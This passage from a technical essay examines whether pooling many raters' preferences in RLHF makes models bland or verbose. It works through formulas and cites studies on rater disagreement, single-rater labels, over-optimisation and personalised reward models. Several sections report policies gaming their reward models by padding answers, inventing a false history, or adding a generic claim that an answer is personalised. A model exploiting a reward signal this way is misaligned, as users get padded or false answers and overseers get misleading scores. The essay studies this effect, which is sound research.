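| C (bland) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, group 1 chooses C over A 12 per cent of the time and group 2 does so 95 per cent of the time. Together they choose C over A in 53.6 per cent of comparisons. The pooled figure is the same for C against B, and A and B tie. A single reward model can reproduce all three pooled results by scoring C 0.14 points above the other two. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy gives C 68 per cent of the time and A and B 16 per cent each. If β is 0.05, it gives C 90 per cent of the time.

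A leads C by two points in group 1, so a policy trained on that group alone would give A almost every time, and its answers would be just as uniform but not bland.

The pooled reward model correctly ranks C highest, because C has the highest average value. If the model had learned the average values exactly, C would lead by 0.5 points and the policy would give it 99 per cent of the time. The policy favours C because a single policy has to serve both groups, and a more accurate average would make the answers even blander.

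### When the majority wins instead

With two equal, mirror-image groups, the compromise C wins only if its value exceeds the average value of a vivid answer, which is 0.5 here. If C is merely inoffensive, and both groups value it at 0 instead of 1, the policy gives C only 11 per cent of the time and A and B about 45 per cent each.

The result also depends on group sizes. If C is again worth 1 but group 1 makes up 60 per cent of the raters, the policy gives A 73 per cent of the time, C 27 per cent and B less than 1 per cent. If raters compare every pair equally often, A overtakes C once group 1 exceeds about 56 per cent of the raters. Pooling then produces the majority's favourite, and Slocum and colleagues showed that optimisation over-represents it.

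Critics of pooling sometimes conflate a model that suits hardly anyone with one that suits only the majority. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses the term "preference mediocrity" for the first outcome, in which a single reward signal suits hardly anyone. But Gârbacea also gives an example in which 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful caveats, and expects the trained model to be direct. That model would disappoint the minority but give the majority the answers they prefer.

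A minority can't veto an answer by strongly disliking it either. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) analyse a case of this kind in *The Sign Estimator*. Suppose 70 per cent of raters value an answer one point above the alternative and 30 per cent value it ten points below. The answer is 2.3 points worse on average, yet raters choose it 51.2 per cent of the time. Stronger dislike would hardly change that figure, because the minority already rejects the answer almost every time. Pooling therefore favours an inoffensive answer only if raters choose it more often than the alternatives, however strongly a few of them dislike those alternatives.

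### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a pooled reward model learns in general. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. In the worked example, C's average is 53.6 per cent and A's is 48.2.

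They also prove that, except for some unusual distributions, this ranking matches the ranking by average value if raters' deviations from the average have the same distribution for every answer. Vivid and bland answers are unlikely to meet this condition, since people disagree more about vivid ones. When it fails, the Borda count can rank an answer above one with a higher average value.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example of what they call "mediocrity promotion" in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. One third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preference. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the highest Borda count, even though its average value is 1 and the long and short summaries each average 1.33.

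However, raters choose the medium summary over either alternative only 50.3 per cent of the time, so this kind of mediocrity appears only under very strong optimisation. If the reference model produces all three summaries equally often, the policy produces the medium one 36 per cent of the time with β at 0.1 and 64 per cent with β at 0.01.

Shirali and colleagues also tested a similar mixture on a real model, Llama-3-8B, with simulated raters who wanted long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the average value on 89.6 per cent of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9 per cent. Pooling distorted the ranking only slightly, even though the raters were designed to disagree.

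### The candidates affect the winner

The Borda count averages an answer's win rate over its rivals, so it depends on which answers the raters see. Suppose raters always choose consistently, and D is a slightly worse version of the bland answer C. Sixty per cent of raters rank the answers A, C, D, B, and the rest rank them B, C, D, A. Then A beats every other answer by 60 to 40. But C beats D every time, B 60 per cent of the time and A 40 per cent of the time. Its average is 67 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for A, so C has the highest Borda count. Without D, A would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other head to head.

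Surveys suggest such reversals are possible with real opinions. Shirali and colleagues estimated how much different political groups valued each option in 1,519 Pew Research Center questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 20 per cent of the questions and the top option in 9 per cent. On a question about buying an electric car, the Borda count put a middling option first, although no group ranked it higher than second.

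Having several near-identical bland candidates can therefore help the best of them win. The reference model usually writes the candidates, so if an earlier stage made its outputs less varied, pooling could become more likely to favour a bland answer.

### What anonymous labels leave out

A pooled reward model can't distinguish a divided population from an undecided one. In the worked example, people choose C over A 53.6 per cent of the time because the groups disagree, but the figure could be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

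Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a related limit on prediction. If there are K groups, each with at least a share ρ of the raters, a single Bradley–Terry model has an extra loss of at least

2ρK · Var(p₁, …, p_K)

where pₖ is group k's average probability of choosing the preferred answer and the variance is averaged over prompts. For C against A, the two groups' probabilities are 0.12 and 0.95, so the bound is 0.35. The pooled model's actual loss is 0.691, hardly better than the 0.693 of a coin toss, while a model that knew each rater's group would have a loss of 0.278. More data wouldn't close that gap. But the theorem concerns how well a model predicts choices, and it applies whether the winner is bland or vivid.

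Even a little information about who gave each label helps distinguish disagreement between people from indecision. If each person in the worked example compared C with A twice, their two choices would match 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in an undecided population. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person in this way to estimate disagreement and partly correct DPO for it.

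Gwern proposed attaching a rater identifier to each label so that the model learns each rater's taste separately. A user could then ask for an answer to suit a particular rater, or an invented one. Suppose 100 raters each pick a random number from 1 to 10 and the model memorises their picks. It has no memorised pick for a 101st rater, so it should spread its guesses over the range. Each identifier could still lead to a single sharpened answer, so the variety would come from changing identifiers, much as MoDA's variety comes from its numbered roles.

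### How badly pooling serves users

Researchers have disagreed about how much pooling raters can reduce average value. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss as distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the trained policy's average value. Values lie between 0 and 1, and a factor s controls how consistently raters choose the answer they value more. The paper calls this factor β, but it is not the KL weight. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about s and at most of order s² when the policy may move any distance from the reference model. When that distance is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially in s. An alternative method looks for a policy that no other permitted policy can beat in comparisons, and its distortion never exceeds about s/2.

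In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers in the preference data and those the reference model gives. If the two distributions match, RLHF with capped rewards has a distortion of order s, the best possible up to a constant. If they don't, the distortion also grows with the size of the mismatch. A developer who reuses comparisons of other models' answers could well have such a mismatch, but the exponential loss no longer looks like an unavoidable result of pooling.

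Neither result settles whether blandness comes from pooling many raters. In the worked example, a policy that always gave C would have no distortion, because no single policy has a higher average value. So RLHF can serve its users well on average and still give them all the bland answer.

### How much raters disagree

Raters differ, and mostly not by mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections that kept several people's labels for each pair of answers. With slight preferences excluded, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, or over 30 per cent overall. The researchers then classified samples of these disagreements by hand. The table shows the main causes, and one disagreement could have several.

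| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |

Disagreement among raters barely changed reward models' predictions. One model trained on every individual MultiPref label gave its higher-scoring answer an average 66 per cent chance of winning when raters disagreed, and 67 per cent when they agreed. This looks more like reflecting some raters' preferences than finding a compromise. But the test compared only two answers at a time, so it can't show whether a third, blander answer would have scored higher than both.

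Finished models don't clearly give compromise answers either. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. For each everyday prompt, people chose among answers that expressed opposing values, a balanced answer and a model's default. With the defaults left out, people's average scores centred on "balanced", with many people on each side. But the English answers of 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, rather than near the middle, where they should be if pooling had made the models a compromise between these people. The raters who trained the models may have shared that leaning, though, and an answer can lean one way on values and still be bland.

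The survey team also found that raters may never see the answers they would prefer. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. A reward model can't learn a preference that none of the answers satisfies, however many raters it learns from.

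The effect of pooling is similarly hard to isolate in experiments with pictures. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, asked for deliberately unattractive images. One prompt described a dim street with a barely visible red bus. A reward model scored a conventional picture at 14.56 and the picture that fitted the prompt at 11.89. Averaging many tastes could produce this result, but so could training on the ratings of one person who likes bright, clear pictures.

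### What one rater should change

Training on one person's labels removes any compromise between different people's tastes. If pooling causes blandness, the policy should then move from the bland answer C to A or B, provided that the candidates include them. The change should be largest on prompts that divide people, such as requests for stories or advice, and absent where everyone agrees. If the answers stay bland, that person may like bland answers, or the blandness may come from the reference model or from errors in the reward model.

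Hidden context can also vary within one person, since Siththaranjan and colleagues count changing moods and criteria as well as identity. They trained three reward models, one on comparisons that people had labelled for helpfulness, one on comparisons labelled for harmlessness, and one on both sets. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52 per cent of the time, the harmlessness model 4 per cent and the combined model 25 per cent. A single rater who wanted bold answers on some days and cautious ones on others could likewise lead a reward model to favour something in between.

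Pooling explains long answers less well than bland ones. If every rater values length equally, answers grow by the same amount with one rater or forty. Raters often disagree about length, but that should usually moderate the growth, because those who prefer shorter answers lower the pooled reward for each extra token.

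## Whether the effect persists with a single rater

Using a single rater removes the compromise between different people's preferences, but that rater's tastes, the reward model's errors and the optimiser remain. Most of the experiments closest to this setting use a language model as the rater instead of a person, and some data that appears to come from one rater comes from dozens of people.

### One label per pair is still pooling

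Many collections of comparisons hold a single label for each pair of answers. No disagreement is visible in such data, so it is easy to read as the choices of one person. But if different people labelled different pairs, a reward model that doesn't know who they were still learns an average. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the usual assumption as

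P(A over B) = E[P(A over B | h)]

where h is a person drawn at random from the population. The number of labels per pair doesn't appear in it.

They illustrate the drawback with a question on which 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. Always giving the majority's answer pleases 51 per cent of people, while giving each answer as often as people prefer it pleases about 50 per cent (0.51² + 0.49²). A system that knows who is asking could please everyone.

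Developers nevertheless have a good reason to collect only a few labels from each of many raters. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a reward model's error on its training labels can differ from its error on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never reaches zero, however many labels each rater gives. For a fixed number of labels, it is smallest when each label comes from a new rater. A developer who collects labels this way and then discards the raters' identities has pooled the raters as thoroughly as possible.

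An automated judge applies one standard to every pair, but that standard may itself be a compromise between many raters, since a judge such as GPT-4 was trained on their preferences through RLHF.

| Possible cause | One person labels every pair | One automated judge labels every pair | Many people, one label per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the reward model | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Sharpening | Remains | Remains | Remains |
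| Preference for long or familiar text | That person's | The judge's | The average rater's |
| Compromise between people | Gone | Perhaps inherited | Remains |

### What the formulas predict for one person

In the worked example of length drift, a reward of 0.01 points per token moved the mean answer from 100 tokens to 260, with β at 0.1. Suppose two people label the data, and one doesn't care about length while the other values it at 0.02 points per token. Policies trained on each person alone would average 100 and 420 tokens, and a policy trained on both would average about 250. Training a separate policy for each rater would change who gets the long answers but hardly change the average length. A rater who dislikes long answers would get short ones, but such people seem to be rare.

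Outputs should be even more uniform with a single rater, because pooling opposed tastes shrinks the differences in reward. In the earlier example with two groups and three answers, the pooled policy gave the bland answer C about four times as often as the vivid answer A. With the same β of 0.1, a policy trained on one person from the group that likes A would give A nearly 500 million times as often as C.

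If a single judge always picks A over C, the Bradley–Terry formula has no best-fitting gap between the two scores, because a wider gap always makes the labels more probable. The learned gap then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores.

One person also gives fewer labels, so chance has a larger effect on what the reward model learns. Suppose someone with no preference about length labels 100 pairs in which the answers differ by 45 tokens. The longer answer should win 50 times, with a standard error of five. If it happens to win 55 times, the reward model may learn a reward of 0.0045 points per token, which adds about 70 tokens to the mean answer with β at 0.1. With 10,000 labels, a result one standard error too high adds only seven. Such errors shorten answers as often as they lengthen them, so they make answer length vary between policies but don't make policies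 verbose on average.

### People, a noisy pool and one GPT-4 prompt

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested whether simulated raters could stand in for people. The experiment is now old and its models are weak, but it compares a single consistent judge with two inconsistent groups. The team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write pairs of answers to 10,000 further instructions. They used three sources of labels:

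- Sixteen crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The team paid 25 cents a pair and about $3,000 in all, which leaves room for only about one label per pair, so this was pooling.
- Thirteen simulated annotators, made from different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003. The team flipped a quarter of their labels at random.
- One GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0, which removes randomness from the model's choice of words.

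To measure inconsistency, they checked how often one label for a pair disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source, and called this rate the variance. They optimised against the reward models with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers. The last column of the table shows how often people preferred the PPO model's answers to those of text-davinci-003. For the starting model, the figure was 44 per cent.

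| Source of labels | Variance | Did quality fall under strong optimisation? | Human win rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| Thirteen annotators with flipped labels | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

A further test by the same team suggests that over-optimisation comes from label noise, although the middle column suggests that it comes from having many raters. The team used best-of-n to test the 13 annotators without flipped labels and the single GPT-4 prompt with flipped labels. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with more samples, even with all 13 annotators. With flips, over-optimisation seemed to appear for the single prompt too, although it was strongest with both flips and 13 annotators. Disagreement between annotators was therefore not enough to make the win rate fall, and perhaps not necessary.

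The effect of flipping labels is easy to work out. If people would choose A with probability p, flipping a quarter of the labels changes the recorded share to

0.25 + 0.5p

With a quarter of the labels flipped, an answer that would otherwise always win now wins 75 per cent of the time, so no gap in reward can exceed log 3, or about 1.1 points. Small gaps shrink by half. The reward model would still rank any two answers in the right order given unlimited data, but measuring a slight preference equally well takes four times as many labels because the preference is halved. For slight preferences, 10,000 of these labels give about as much information as 2,500 clean ones.

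A single careless person could make as many mistakes, so this source of over-optimisation would remain with one rater. It is less clear how much of it real raters cause. Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 per cent of labels and chose 25 because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation. The simulated pool also had a higher variance than the crowdworkers. The simulation therefore resembles the human results partly because its noise rate was chosen to produce over-optimisation, and the resemblance isn't independent evidence that noise caused the fall with people.

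### A judge that marks its own pupils

In the test for over-optimisation, each source of labels also judged the trained models, although the simulated pool did so without the flips. As with Gao and colleagues' gold judge, the test can't show whether the judge prefers padding, so the lack of a fall under the GPT-4 prompt doesn't show whether those answers were verbose.

The human win rates avoid this problem, because people judged every policy. The policy trained on the single judge, GPT-4, beat the one trained on the noisy pool by seven points. Similar measurements had standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance. But the two sources differed in more than the number of raters. The pool included weaker models and a lot of random error, and the team compared PPO models after 30 steps for GPT-4 and 40 for the pool. Dubois and colleagues conclude that a single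 consistent annotator is better for training a model that people will use. Their data supports using cleaner labels, which one good judge can provide, but doesn't show that having fewer raters helps in itself.

People also chose the longer answer 62 per cent of the time, and the simulated pool 64 per cent. A policy could therefore do better with the human judges by writing more. Ruling this out would require the answer lengths, which the appendices give for the crowdworkers and the noisy pool but not for the single GPT-4 judge.

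| Method | Crowdworkers' labels: mean characters | Noisy pool's labels: mean characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 278 | 278 |
| Best-of-4 | 479 | 483 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 | 570 |
| Best-of-128 | 680 | 705 |
| PPO, 20 steps | not reported | 638 |
| PPO, 40 steps | 683 | not reported |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 | 863 |
| PPO, 200 steps | 496 | not reported |

The paper's main text gives two lengths in characters (278 and 570) but lists PPO's as "637 tokens". The PPO figure must also be in characters, since it matches the appendix and the team capped answers at 300 tokens.

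Length grew early, while quality was still improving. PPO performed best after 40 to 80 steps, and with the crowdworkers' labels the answers were longest at 40 steps and shorter again by 200. A curve of win rates that rises and then falls is a poor guide to verbosity, because most of the lengthening can happen while the win rate is still rising. PPO on the noisy pool's labels, however, was still producing longer answers at 80 steps. The labels may not explain this difference, because the team used a β of 0.002 with the noisy pool's labels and 0.02 with the crowdworkers', and the two reward models scored on different scales.

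Some of the extra text was false. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model wrote that the German people had. After PPO on the noisy pool's labels, the model gave a long, made-up history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it something like "Berlinius".

### A consistent judge doesn't prevent over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues' gold judge was as consistent as a judge can be, yet the scores it gave rose and then fell as optimisation continued. This result is compatible with the GPT-4 result from *AlpacaFarm* if consistency only delays the fall.

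Best-of-n moves the policy from its starting point by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. For the 1,024 samples that Dubois and colleagues used, this is 5.9, with a square root of 2.4. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 samples, where the square root is 3.2. If quality under the GPT-4 judge peaked between those two points, Dubois and colleagues would have seen only a steady rise. A late peak is plausible because over-optimisation began later with larger proxy reward models in Gao's tests, and the *AlpacaFarm* reward models, at 7 billion parameters, were more than twice the size of Gao's largest, although they learned from a tenth as many comparisons.

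Neither experiment had one person label all the pairs. The gold judge and the GPT-4 prompt could each label any number of pairs without getting tired, and both came from earlier training on human preferences.

### Repeated rounds with the same judge

A developer who uses DPO can let the judge reject the longer answers by repeating the process. In each round, the latest policy generates new answers, the judge compares them, and DPO trains the policy on those comparisons.

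*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used one fixed reward model to label the training data in every round. Without a penalty on length, answers by the third round were almost three times as long as GPT-4's (5,600 against 2,000 in the paper's units), and the win rate adjusted for length was far below the unadjusted one. The reward model evidently kept scoring longer answers higher as they grew. With a length penalty, the policy improved without a large increase in length. This is good evidence that answers can grow when one fixed judge supplies every label, although the reward model's bias towards length may have come from whoever labelled its training data.

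Self-judging removes the outside judge too. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the same model writes the answers and, when prompted to act as a judge, scores them. DPO then trains it on the preferences, and the new model takes both roles in the next round. The paper calls this "a kind of virtuous circle", because the model got better at judging as well as at following instructions. But if the model favours long answers when judging, it trains itself to write them, and this bias can carry over from round to round because no judge with different preferences compares the answers.

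Other self-judging methods use the model's probabilities instead of a written verdict, which makes the consequences easier to calculate. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a reward equal to the current policy's own log probability of an answer, log π(y | x). With a KL penalty towards that same policy, the formula for the ideal policy gives

new π(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Sharpening can happen without a rater. Suppose a model gives two answers 60 and 40 per cent of the time, with β at 1. Each round doubles the exponent on these starting probabilities, so the first answer's share rises to 69 per cent, then 84, then 96. The result has the same form as typicality bias with α at 1.

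This reward tends to favour short answers, because longer texts usually have a lower total log probability.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses a self-reward that favours long answers instead. After a first round of DPO, the model scores new answers by DPO's implicit reward, which tends to rise with their length. If each token is on average 0.05 higher in log probability than under the reference model and β is 0.1, every extra token earns 0.005 points. The method therefore subtracts a penalty α for each character:

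β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) − α · length

It sets α so that preferred and rejected answers have the same average length. That stops length from predicting the label on average, but it assumes that better answers aren't longer.

When the model itself replaces the rater, answers can get longer or shorter depending on how the model turns its own outputs into a reward. Any uniformity that appears can't be a compromise between human labellers, because no people label the data.

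### Personalised rewards can still favour length

A developer can give the reward model information about who is asking, instead of training it on one person's labels. The policy then doesn't need to find one answer that suits everybody.

In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave their models a question and a profile of the user. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO against two kinds of reward model. One was an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and the other was a generative reward model, a language model that writes a critique before scoring an answer for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. An automated judge compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4o's.

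| Training | Mean tokens | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward | 995 | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| Generative reward | 409 | 58.9% | 59.5% |
| Generative reward, with answers revised after critique | 447 | 62.6% | 64.1% |

Under the Bradley–Terry reward, answers grew longer during training and ended up more than twice as long as under the generative reward, but won less often. The policy also learned to point out that its answers were personalised. One answer about restaurants near a robotics exhibition mentioned the user's Tesla, compared a restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of servo motors, and ended with a note that it "fully takes into account the user's professional background". That note could be added to almost any answer for almost any user, so even a personalised policy can be both verbose and bland.

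The padding could hardly have been predicted from a standard test of the reward models. At 14 billion parameters, the Bradley–Terry model picked the preferred answer 78.7 per cent of the time and the generative one 80.6 per cent. But the generative model's advantage in length may not come from writing critiques. A quarter of its score was for naturalness, which the team defined partly as avoiding verbose expressions, so its criteria explicitly penalised padding.

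The preferences came from GPT-4o, not real people. It scored the answers, and the team kept pairs whose scores differed by more than two points out of five. The experiment shows that telling the reward model about the user doesn't stop length from growing, but it doesn't show what would happen to length if the preferences were one real user's own choices.

### How much one person's labels can teach

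A person who wants their own reward model faces a shortage of data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) found that a reward model fitted to one simulated user needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. A real person might need to provide more, since simulated users don't change their minds much.

Their alternative is to learn a small set of base reward functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on from many users, and then estimate only the weights λ that a new user gives them:

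r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Personalising answers this way needs about a twenty-fifth of the labels. In a test with 28 volunteers, personalised answers based on 15 comparisons from each person beat GPT-4o's ordinary answers 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 57 to 77). Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering.

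The study can't show whether personalisation lengthens answers, because the prompts told the model to write a single paragraph that wasn't too long. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of the base functions, so in principle it can overvalue length if they do. A new user's 15 choices might correct this error if it shows up in those 15 pairs, but not if it appears only in much longer answers.

Personalised reward models also remain inaccurate. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of answers that were similar in general quality but differed in whether they met one user's stated needs. The best judge, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly in 72 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the subject, without seeing the user's profile. Reward models fine-tuned for personalisation were correct in 49 to 68 per cent. Gemini-3-Flash had also written the answers, which may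 have helped it, and the benchmark has only one question per user, which disadvantages methods that learn from a person's history. Even so, a reward model that predicts a person's preferences this poorly could easily learn to reward something simpler, such as length.

The gain from a personal reward model depends on how much people disagree. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the five people who had given the most labels in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data. At least one of the five dissented on 49 per cent of pairs, but each agreed with the majority 81 to 87 per cent of the time. A separate reward model for each person predicted that person's choices about as well as one pooled model did. On this task, a policy trained on any one person's preferences would probably write much the same summaries, at about the same length, as a policy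 trained on all five people's preferences.

With simulated users designed to have conflicting tastes, however, the separate models did far better than the pooled one. But fitting a reward model to one user lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by as much as 20 per cent. Dong and colleagues measured only the accuracy of reward models and didn't train policies, so the effect on the length and variety of outputs is an inference.

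### When one person's judgement changes

A single rater can still be inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched the PRISM ratings for cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical prompts and answers more than once. In 20 per cent of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. For the median participant, the figure was 56 per cent. The median is probably so much higher because it counts every participant equally, including those with very few such pairs.

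In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same, yet the ratings differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the same short reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference to report. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

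These were ratings of single answers, and direct comparisons may be steadier. A rater in a generous mood may add ten points to every answer, but this shift cancels when they compare two answers in one sitting. In *PEBS*, Raj separates this kind of shift, the offset, from the slope, which is how far apart a rater scores good and bad answers. Adjusting both for each rater cut the error in predicting new PRISM ratings by 8.6 per cent.

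The slope of a rater's scale doesn't cancel. If a developer trains directly on the ratings, a rater who spreads them twice as widely doubles every difference in reward, which has the same effect as halving β. In the worked example, the length drift would double from 160 tokens to 320, even though the rater's order of preference was the same.

Random inconsistency acts like the flipped labels in *AlpacaFarm*, but a person's lapses may lean in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain during the work shifts what raters reward. They write the recorded preference as an average over the rater's states:

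P(A over B) = E[P(A over B | s)]

This is the pooling formula with a state s in place of a person h, so one person's changing moods could favour a bland compromise, just as differences between people can. The paper describes tests for this effect but reports no measurement of its size.

Tiredness could affect length in the same way. Suppose a rater has no preference about length when rested but, when tired, doesn't read closely and picks the longer of two answers 80 per cent of the time. If the rater is tired for 30 per cent of the comparisons, the longer answer wins 59 per cent of them overall. With a typical length difference of 45 tokens between the two answers and β at 0.1, the mean answer would grow from 100 tokens to about 230. The reward model would have learned the labels correctly, so collecting more labels from the same person under the same conditions wouldn't help.

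### One person's 5,445 choices

Gwern, whose explanation of bland models appeared in the previous section, has described what prolonged rating is like. Over about a week, he made 5,445 choices between pictures in Midjourney, an image generator that builds a personal profile from a user's choices.

Personalisation visibly weakened the house style, which he describes as heavy on colour and single centred figures, often sexualised women. This fits the prediction that one person's labels can move a model away from a shared taste. But he noticed little benefit after roughly the first 400 choices. He thought this was because most pairs showed two unrelated pictures, so a choice revealed little about why he had made it. He also thought a good model should have predicted more than 95 per cent of his answers. A choice that the model can predict with 95 per cent confidence carries at most 0.29 bits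 of information, compared with one bit for a choice equally likely to go either way.

His own taste was less of a safeguard than one might expect. He had to force himself not to take "the easy path" of choosing the glossy, polished and unoriginal picture, and this became harder after he had rated many. Although he disliked the house style and was trying to escape it, comparing pictures quickly was part of what drew him towards it. A less determined rater might have taught the model the same style again.

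This is one person's account of generating pictures, with no controlled comparison, and the company's method may differ a good deal from the training described here. It does suggest that a rater's quick choices can differ from their considered taste, and a reward model would then learn the quick choices. Gwern also proposes changing the objective so that training rewards the best picture in a batch of, say, 100 instead of the average one. A generator that makes the same picture every time would then score no higher with 100 attempts than with one.

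### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies compares policies trained on one person's labels with otherwise identical policies trained on many people's. The comparison needn't be expensive. Ten people could each label the same 10,000 pairs of answers, which would give ten single-rater datasets. A pooled dataset of the same size would take each pair's label from a randomly chosen member of the group. At the 25 cents a pair that Dubois and colleagues paid, the labels would cost $25,000. At their estimate of up to a minute per pair, each person would need up to about 170 hours, so the labelling should be spread over many weeks, with the pairs in random order and some repeated to measure fatigue and inconsistency.

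The pooled labels would be less consistent than any one person's, and *AlpacaFarm* suggests that this alone could change the result. The researchers should therefore train another set of policies on single-rater labels, with enough labels flipped at random to match the consistency of the pooled set. They should also compare policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model instead of the same β, because one person's labels will often produce larger gaps in reward.

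The candidate answers would have to include distinctive ones. Each person would then judge the policies without knowing which was which, and outside readers would mark unnecessary text and generic content.

If pooling causes blandness, the single-rater policies should give less bland answers than the pooled policy on prompts the ten people disagree on, even with the added flips. Their answers should be about as long on average as the pooled policy's, and repeated answers to the same prompt should be at least as similar to each other as the pooled policy's are.
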